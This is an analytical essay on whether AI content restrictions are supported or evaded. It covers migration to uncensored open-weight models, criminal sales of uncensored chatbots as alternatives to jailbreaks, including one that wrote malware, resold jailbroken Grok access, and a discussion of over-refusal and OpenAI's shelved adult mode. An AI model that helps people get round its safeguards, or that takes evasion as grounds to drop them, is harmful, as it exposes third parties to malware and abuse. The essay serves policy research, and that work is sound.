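| What people did | Hours | Share of affected hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kept using the same sites through a VPN | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

Three times as many hours went to evasion as to switching. If chatbot users reacted to a new restriction in the same proportions, the restriction would still reduce harm as long as those who switched did less than twice as much harm as before.

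Search data alone suggest much more switching. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, and searches for one that did not had risen by 48%. These figures don't show how many visitors switched sites, because the percentages start from different totals and searches made through a VPN may appear to come from another state. Measures of search interest in uncensored AI would have similar weaknesses.

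Switching is also easier for pornography than for AI. The sites that ignored the laws are close substitutes for the blocked ones and a click away. Running an uncensored model at home takes suitable hardware and some technical confidence, and the model will be worse than ChatGPT at many tasks. This suggests fewer than 20% of affected chatbot use would move to uncensored models. Websites that offer such models to anyone with a browser could make switching easier, and Lin and colleagues found 52 of them.

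### Reddit communities that moved

Bans on Reddit communities help show who leaves and how they behave afterwards. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. After Reddit took action against them, members of both set up their own websites. The table compares the 120 days before and after each move.

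| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Both communities lost more than half their users, and Incels lost seven in eight. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found statistically significant drops in newcomers and posts. The totals for Incels are less reassuring, because the much smaller group on the new site wrote 15% more over the whole period than the old group had.

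The average member of the new sites posted more, but mainly because the most active people had moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched individuals by username and found that these people posted less than they had on Reddit. If AI users behave the same way, a restriction might drive away only a few people, but they would be among the heaviest users. A small share of people could then account for a much larger share of any harm.

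After the move, users of The_Donald became more toxic and more hostile towards their opponents, but most of the changes among Incels users were too small to distinguish from chance. So moving to a site with looser rules is not always followed by worse behaviour.

The comparison is limited because forums are social. Members can egg one another on, and the leaders of both communities organised the move. Someone who switches to an uncensored model usually does so alone, with no group to impress or follow, though the model itself may encourage them, as some altered models do.

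### Tighter rules or new open-weight models

Sokhansanj's timeline suggests that people publish more uncensored models after new open-weight models come out. If strict rules on hosted models created the demand, the increases should instead come soon after those rules tighten. New uncensored models multiplied after Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 in July 2023, and again after releases by Mistral and other developers. Growth was strongest in the second half of 2024 and slowed in 2025, which Sokhansanj attributes to fewer notable new models for people to alter.

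A few enthusiasts do much of this work. One account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories, and the five most popular accounts received 61% of the downloads. When a company releases a new model, these people can quickly alter or repackage it and publish the result, regardless of how many users want it. The number of uncensored models therefore depends heavily on how much material these few people have to work with.

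Sokhansanj didn't compare the timeline with when providers changed their rules. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart for the first wave anyway, because OpenAI's models became stricter in June 2023, only a month before Llama 2 came out.

The later growth in uncensored models fits the release of new models better than it fits refusals by hosted chatbots. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. According to tests by The Future of Free Speech, hosted chatbots became less restrictive during part of that period, at least on controversial political topics. If their refusals had been the main cause, the growth should have slowed.

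People may turn to uncensored models because of refusals by the original open-weight models, rather than by ChatGPT. An uncensored version of Qwen removes Alibaba's restrictions, so people would still have a reason to make one if ChatGPT allowed everything. Some users may choose an open-weight model for privacy, find that it refuses too much and then look for an uncensored version. OpenAI could not win those users back by relaxing its own rules.

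Downloads would be a better test than the number of new models, since they are closer to what users want. A researcher could record daily downloads of existing uncensored models and see whether they jump when a major chatbot tightens its rules. The test would work best when nobody had just released an important open-weight model. Hugging Face shows only download totals for the past month and for all time, so the researcher would have to start recording them before the rules changed.

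### Criminal and ordinary demand

Most people who make uncensored models advertise them for general use or for sex. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied for words that indicated a purpose, and many models had more than one.

| Advertised purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or other adult roleplay | 3,446 | 30% |
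| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |

The 52 websites follow a similar pattern, with 37 offering adult roleplay and only ten offering help with hacking or malicious code. An advertised purpose doesn't show what people do with a model, and "general uncensored content" could cover almost anything. But the figures suggest that much of the demand comes from people who want to write or read things that hosted chatbots refuse to produce.

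Lin and colleagues classify adult roleplay and storytelling as "cybercriminal activities", along with hacking and writing malware. This makes the criminal market look larger than it is. Some of the roleplay they found involved child sexual abuse, which is a serious crime in many countries even when the material is fictional. But erotica about adults is legal in much of the world, so a site that offers it may not be breaking any law.

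Only 32 of 16,106 listings collected from three criminal forums concerned uncensored models. The search relied on the models' names, so it would have missed sellers who hide which model they are using. The 32 listings are therefore better evidence that a criminal market exists than of its size.

Some criminals have a clear reason to switch to uncensored models, because a jailbreak stops working once the provider fixes the weakness, whereas an uncensored model keeps answering. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Sophos found an uncensored chatbot advertised on a hacking forum for $35 to $75 a month. The seller presented it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Sophos thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Qwen. When Sophos researchers asked for simple malware, the chatbot supplied code,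 which they didn't run.

This is a plausible case of safeguards driving criminals to uncensored models, but the advertisement doesn't show how many people subscribed. Other sellers still use hosted models despite the safeguards, including one that secretly resold jailbroken access to Grok.

Criminals' switching to uncensored models is a weak argument for looser rules. A company could keep a malware writer as a customer only by agreeing to write malware. If the criminal pays for a less capable chatbot instead, the rule has at least made the crime harder. The argument is stronger when someone switches because a model refused to write a love scene, since the provider could allow the scene and keep its safeguards against malware. A provider that wants to know whether its rules backfire should therefore look at people who leave over harmless requests, and at what they ask for later.

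### How many people switch and what harm they do

None of these studies measured the share of chatbot users who move to an uncensored model because of a restriction. The download figures give a very rough idea of scale. If each of the 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj counted came from a different person, those people would equal about 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in April 2026. The real number of downloaders is probably much lower because of repeat downloads. But the count ends in September 2025 and leaves out people who use uncensored models through websites. Lin and colleagues report that one of the better-known roleplay sites had more than 14,000 active users, a tiny number compared with ChatGPT's.

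Many people who download uncensored models probably still use their old chatbot. Someone can use ChatGPT at work and an uncensored model for erotica in the evening. Counting cancelled subscriptions would miss this shift, because the person remains an OpenAI customer even though the requests most likely to break its rules now go to the uncensored model.

OpenAI could find out more from its age checks, which mistakenly apply the stricter teenage rules to some adults. It could compare adults whom the system narrowly classified as teenagers with similar adults whom it narrowly classified as adults. If more of those classified as teenagers stopped using ChatGPT or used it less, the stricter rules would be the likely cause. To learn where those people went, OpenAI would have to ask them or work with researchers who have browsing data from volunteers.

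There is even less evidence about harm, and most of it comes from users' own accounts of what they do with uncensored models. WYSU reports that several users of the social network X said they had made pornography with altered models. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. WYSU doesn't report whether the answers were accurate. It also doesn't report whether the person had tried a hosted chatbot first, so it is impossible to say whether a restriction led them to the uncensored model.

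Switching to an uncensored model to write erotica about adults adds no harm in itself. Sokhansanj's tests show that these models would also answer many dangerous requests, but nobody knows how often people who switch make such requests. Researchers could survey ordinary users about which chatbot they used before, why they changed and what they use the new model for. Few criminals would answer honestly, so a better source on them would be devices seized by police, which may still hold the model and a record of the conversations.

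## How to tell accepted rules from evaded ones

A provider has to measure support for a rule separately from evasion of it. Some ICML reviewers who had asked for a ban on language models apparently went on to use them. Other people dislike a rule but never break it, perhaps because they have no use for what it forbids. A provider that looked only at evasion might scrap a rule that most people want or keep one that nobody wants.

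The table sorts four AI rules by how much support they have among the people they bind and how many of those people evade them.

| | Low evasion | High evasion |
|---|---|---|
| High support | Ban on sexual material involving children | ICML's ban on language models, among reviewers who preferred it |
| Low support | Possibly OpenAI's limits on political messages tailored to individuals | Limits on erotica for adults |

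The evidence is best for ICML. A detection program found signs of AI in many reviews by people who had preferred its ban on AI, though such programs make mistakes. The evidence on erotica is rougher. Many participants in an OpenAI study wanted adults to have access to it, and most of what filters flagged in public chat logs was sexual, but we can't tell from the logs what share of users evaded a rule.

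High support for the ban on sexual material involving children is inferred from the criminal law of many countries, not from a survey. OpenAI sends NCMEC few reports relative to its number of users, which suggests that few people break this ban, although the reports cover only what OpenAI detects. The entry for political messages is close to a guess, because the filters that researchers run on chat logs don't cover them.

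### Why people break rules they want kept

A person can gain from breaking a rule and still be better off if everyone keeps it. Suppose a conference with 10,000 reviewers bans chatbot-written reviews. Each reviewer who pastes one in anyway saves five hours, but the resulting bad decisions and pointless revisions waste ten hours across the whole group. That is less than four seconds per person, so every reviewer gains by breaking the rule, whatever the others do. But if all 10,000 break it, each saves five hours and loses ten, so a purely selfish reviewer would vote for the ban even while planning to ignore it.

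Some people who break a rule want an exception for themselves. They know that their own purpose is harmless, but the provider can't check this, and they may still be glad that the chatbot refuses strangers.

Others support a rule only for a particular group. A father may want chatbots to refuse erotica to teenagers and still coax one into writing some for himself. He isn't necessarily a hypocrite, because he doesn't support applying the rule to adults. But if a survey asked him only whether chatbots should refuse sexual requests, he might say yes and be counted as supporting a rule he wouldn't accept for himself. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether a rule should exist and whether it should apply to the respondent.

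### What to measure for each rule

A provider should measure support among the people the rule binds, whose views may differ from the general public's. The questions should be specific, because "harmful content" could mean a bomb recipe or a rude joke. Participants should see real examples of what the rule blocks and learn the reason for the rule. They should also hear about its drawbacks, since almost anyone will support a safeguard that seems to have none, and about what might happen without it.

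Evasion is best measured as a share of refusals. The provider can take a random sample of refusals under one rule and read what each user did next. Some give up, some clarify an innocent question, and some disguise the request. Only the last group is clearly trying to evade the rule. The 2024 UK survey couldn't distinguish these groups.

The provider also needs to know how many of those refusals were mistaken. Suppose 400 of 1,000 refusals were mistaken, and users tried again after 300 of the 1,000. The overall retry rate is 30%. But if 200 of those retries followed mistaken refusals, users retried after half of the mistaken refusals and only 17% of the correct ones. That would suggest that the rule is fairly well accepted but the model is badly trained to apply it.

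Successful appeals can reveal the same problem at the account level if the company sorts them by rule. We can't tell from Anthropic's overall success rate whether its mistakes were concentrated in one area, such as cybersecurity or sexual content. Appeals are also a poor guide to what people think of a rule, because those who find it absurd but know they broke it have little reason to appeal.

Finally, the provider should establish who would suffer if it dropped the rule. Users' objections should count for a lot if the harm would fall mainly on them, as with erotica about invented adults, and for much less if it would fall on someone else. Most users of an image generator might oppose a ban on fake nudes of real people, but that would be no reason to lift it, because the people in the pictures had no say.

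### List experiments

People may not admit to breaking a rule, especially if the company that set it is asking. A list experiment lets them answer honestly without revealing that they broke it. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups. People in one group see four ordinary statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal", and report only how many are true. The other group does the same with the same four statements plus "I have evaded this rule". If someone in the second group answers "two", the researchers can't tell which two statements are true of that person.

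Suppose the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1. The only difference between the lists is the extra statement, so it must account for the extra 0.3:

2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3

About 30% of people have therefore evaded the rule. The researchers learn the rate for the group but nothing about any individual.

The calculation assumes that the two groups are alike, which random assignment makes likely if they are large enough. It also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, though a startling addition might make them more guarded about the whole list. Finally, it assumes that people count the fifth statement honestly. If a tenth of the evaders left it out, the estimate would drop from 30% to 27%. An evader who agrees with all four ordinary statements would have to answer "five", which would reveal the evasion, so researchers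 choose those statements so that few people agree with all four.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If people's totals have a standard deviation of about 1 and each group has 500 members, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so with an estimate of 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. Asking 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about three points, and a list experiment would need roughly 17,000 people to match that. List experiments are therefore useless for measuring something that only one person in 1,000 does, such as seeking help with a weapon.

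For more common behaviour, a list experiment could show how many people break a rule they support. Researchers would ask everyone whether they supported the rule, then calculate the evasion rate separately for supporters and opponents. With 1,000 participants split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error for each group would rise to about 18 points, so this would also take a large sample.

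Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the rule. Many people readily admit to tricking a chatbot for fun, so a direct question is enough. An employee who pasted a client's data into ChatGPT has more reason to hide it, so the extra effort makes more sense there.

### What people want AI to refuse

Opinion polls, including The Future of Free Speech's own, suggest that the public supports some restrictions that free-expression groups oppose. But a poll question about a whole category of content doesn't show what people would want restricted in a particular conversation.

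OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked people about particular conversations instead. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

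The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% doesn't mean that four-fifths of people accept OpenAI's rules, because the participants never read the Model Spec. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random ranking would have scored 50%. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

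OpenAI made some changes as a result. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), it clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. It did not adopt two other popular requests. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A "large share" also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said fitted its existing intentions but needed more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions and adds that people completing a short ranking exercise may not have fully weighed the safety concerns.

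OpenAI makes a similar point about its own study. Participants judged erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot, and might have supported it less if they had. The company also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the strictest rules.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same study, shows what people wanted instead of a bare refusal. It includes the criteria that participants rated or wrote for each prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants most wanted the chatbot to warn the manager about the law, challenge the stereotype, describe the advantages of having women in leadership and not suggest advertising for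 men only. They disagreed about tone, with some wanting a clear moral objection and others a neutral answer that didn't scold.

Such disagreement limits how well any single rule can satisfy people. When Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new answers, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer only a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, about 75% of the time. A provider can therefore follow the group's overall preference quite closely and still disappoint many users in individual conversations.

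### Rules written by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write principles and then trained a model to follow them. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles called a constitution.

The participants were 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because such people had given poor-quality answers in a pilot. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements,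 which left 275.

To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement. For a statement s, the score was

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If the two groups agreed with it equally often, that meant about 85% support in each. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score only 0.57 and be left out, even if most participants liked it.

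The participants agreed more than might be expected. The median statement scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split). Their constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic was using. It put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's version seems to have declined more questions about political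 opinions, probably because its principles stressed impartiality. So public input can move refusals from one subject to another rather than simply reduce them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal analysis from May 2026, objects that the process amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method partly addresses this, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across the groups. If 10% of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.81 and pass easily.

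For safety rules, a bigger weakness is that participants didn't have to choose between conflicting principles. The same person can want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible and never to cause harm, but a usage policy has to specify what happens when a request makes it impossible to do both. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model. Meaning Alignment tried to work from hard cases instead. In *OpenAI x DFT*, it asked 500 Americans about divisive situations, such as a user who wants advice about an abortion, and reported that the process helped bridge their differences.

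None of these projects tested whether people are less likely to evade rules the public helped write. Many ICML reviewers broke a rule they had personally agreed to, so approval from 1,000 other people may not improve compliance much.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI's attempt to allow erotica shows how difficult it can be to relax a restriction that many users dislike. The limits come from the Model Spec, not the usage policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version completely prohibited only sexual content involving minors and allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. In practice, ChatGPT often refused. A user complained on OpenAI's forum under the heading "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No" and asked for an adult mode with age checks.

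In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to allow "erotica for verified adults" (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). He compared the plan to age ratings for films and said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Two months earlier he had said he was proud that the company hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT.

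Critics objected for different reasons. The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and worried about addiction among young adults. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, said that even adults should not be able to engage in erotic roleplay with chatbots. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, was less concerned about erotica than about romantic relationships with AI, which could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company".

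OpenAI first planned to launch erotic mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In January its advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to use it. One of them pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

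The age checks were not reliable enough either. At times OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. A separate Financial Times report put the error rate at about 10% of users.

OpenAI could make the system more cautious by treating doubtful cases as minors, but that would shut out more adults. If about 800 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are adults, every percentage point of error among them affects eight million people. Some of them would rather not prove their age, particularly to read erotica.

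The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when engineers trained models on datasets containing sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees thought the project had little to do with OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the profits would be too small to justify the damage to the company's reputation.

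In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode again, saying that it had higher priorities. A spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that "getting the experience right" would take longer, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority reported in *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

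The limits on erotica were still in force in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult-content project had no launch date. OpenAI had not released it by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, OpenAI went ahead with the restricted version for teenagers. In October the child-safety group Common Sense Media called this version an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Even a perfect age check would therefore not have been enough to protect minors, because it would have sent them to this flawed version.

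OpenAI's retreat is little evidence either way about whether the restriction is justified. The investors objected because of profit and reputation. The problems with age prediction and training were good reasons not to launch that product in March 2026, but they don't show that erotica harms adults. Only the advisers' warning about dependency concerns harm to adults, and it applies at least as much to affectionate chats without sex. If Askell is right that romance is the greater danger, a ban on explicit scenes targets the wrong thing. OpenAI could allow a novelist's love scene and still stop ChatGPT from posing as the user's girlfriend.

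Evasion alone would be a weak argument for change. A post on a discussion site, *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, claims that people were having sexual chats with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings, but that is an anecdote. The roleplay traffic on OpenRouter doesn't show how many people left ChatGPT over erotica. OpenAI could have gotten better evidence by launching adult mode for a random half of verified adults and comparing how often each half tried to evade its other rules.

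### Sexual material involving children

The ban on sexual material involving children is close in subject to the ban on adult erotica, but it prevents harm to children, who can't consent, and adults' wish for more freedom does not justify that harm. Altman's promise in October 2025 did not extend to content that harms others, and the forum user who wanted erotica asked OpenAI to verify ages.

OpenAI has been tightening enforcement of this ban while hesitating over erotica. In November 2026 it announced a new image classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and offered it free to approved organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool but finds about as many abusive ones. A flagged image is therefore about twice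 as likely to show abuse, so reviewers spend less time on innocent ones. The classifier still makes mistakes. At one company that tested it, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

ChatGPT now interrupts people who look for child sexual abuse material. It explains the consequences and points them to help, and OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed the approach with child-protection groups, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The explanation may stop someone who already knows the behaviour is wrong and is willing to accept help, but it isn't meant to persuade people that the rule is fair.

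The two rules are harder to separate in practice than in principle. When OpenAI tried to permit erotica, it struggled to keep blocking scenes that involved children or lacked consent. A broad ban can help enforce a narrow one, because a model that never writes about sex is less likely to write about sex with a child. This is a reason to keep a restriction that would otherwise be hard to defend, though the argument should weaken as filters improve.

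### When to enforce, narrow, explain, verify or repeal

A rule that people support and rarely break mainly needs enforcement. The provider can concentrate on catching the few offenders and avoiding mistakes, as OpenAI is trying to do with its new classifier. The provider doesn't need to spend much effort persuading everyone else.

When many people support a rule and still break it, repealing it would take away something they want. The provider should find out what makes the rule hard to keep. If people don't know exactly what the rule forbids, a clear explanation may be enough. If they need exceptions, the provider can offer a legitimate way to get them, as Anthropic does for security researchers. ICML's reviewers were short of time, so lighter workloads might have helped. But when each person gains by breaking a rule that benefits everyone, explaining the rule won't remove the temptation,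 and some risk of being caught is probably necessary.

A rule with little support and a lot of evasion is the best candidate for narrowing, provided the harm it is meant to prevent falls mainly on the users themselves. For example, OpenAI could permit erotica in clearly fictional settings and keep its limits on companionship. If a rule protects a particular group, the provider can verify users and exempt everyone else, but this is worthwhile only if the check works and people are willing to take it. If neither a narrower rule nor verification would prevent enough harm to justify the burden, the provider should repeal the rule.

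Users may rarely evade an unpopular rule because the filter works, because they have little interest in what it blocks, or because those who cared have already left for another model. A provider that sees hardly any attempts should check for the last possibility before it concludes that people have accepted the rule. Participants ranking one answer at a time could easily have missed OpenAI's reason for its rule on tailored political messages. A single persuasive letter to a voter does little damage, but a million letters, each written to exploit one person's fears, might do a great deal. OpenAI should explain this reasoning and then ask people again.

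These suggestions assume that the provider can tell high support from low. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and a rule can move from one side to the other. If OpenAI told the participants in its study that its age checks could let through 12 million minors, support for erotica might fall without anyone's basic values changing.

### Rare and serious harm to others

The strongest reason not to judge a rule by support and evasion is that neither measures harm. A rule against helping with biological weapons might still be worth keeping even if it irritated most biologists and most of the people it blocked could find a way round it. By the formula e + dk, a rule that most people evade can still prevent some of the harm, and even a small part of the harm from an epidemic is large.

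Popularity isn't part of that formula, so it affects the result only if dislike of the rule leads more people to evade it or leave, or adds to the burden on legitimate users. A moral objection to unpopular rules is that a private company has no right to impose them on hundreds of millions of people. This objection is strong when the rules protect users from their own choices, but much weaker when they protect people who never agreed to bear the risk.

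Surveys are particularly unreliable in such cases because they will almost never include anyone who would try to cause an epidemic. The participants will be people who find the rule a nuisance and would never have done any harm. Their opinions are a fair measure of how much the rule inconveniences people, but the provider can learn almost nothing from them about what it prevents.

A guessed risk of catastrophe can justify almost any rule, so a company that cites such a risk should have to say who would be harmed and how, and to show that its model gives real help that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. If it can't, the rule should be judged like any other, by how widely people support and evade it.

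The advisers' warning about erotica is a harder case, because suicide is a grave harm but the victim would usually be the user. In March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In the best-known case, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. That allegation supports strict rules on self-harm and caution about emotional dependence, but it doesn't show that an explicit story would have made things worse. A temporary limit on erotic chats is defensible until there is better evidence, because OpenAI can lift it later. The case for keeping the limit indefinitely depends on OpenAI doing the research it promised.
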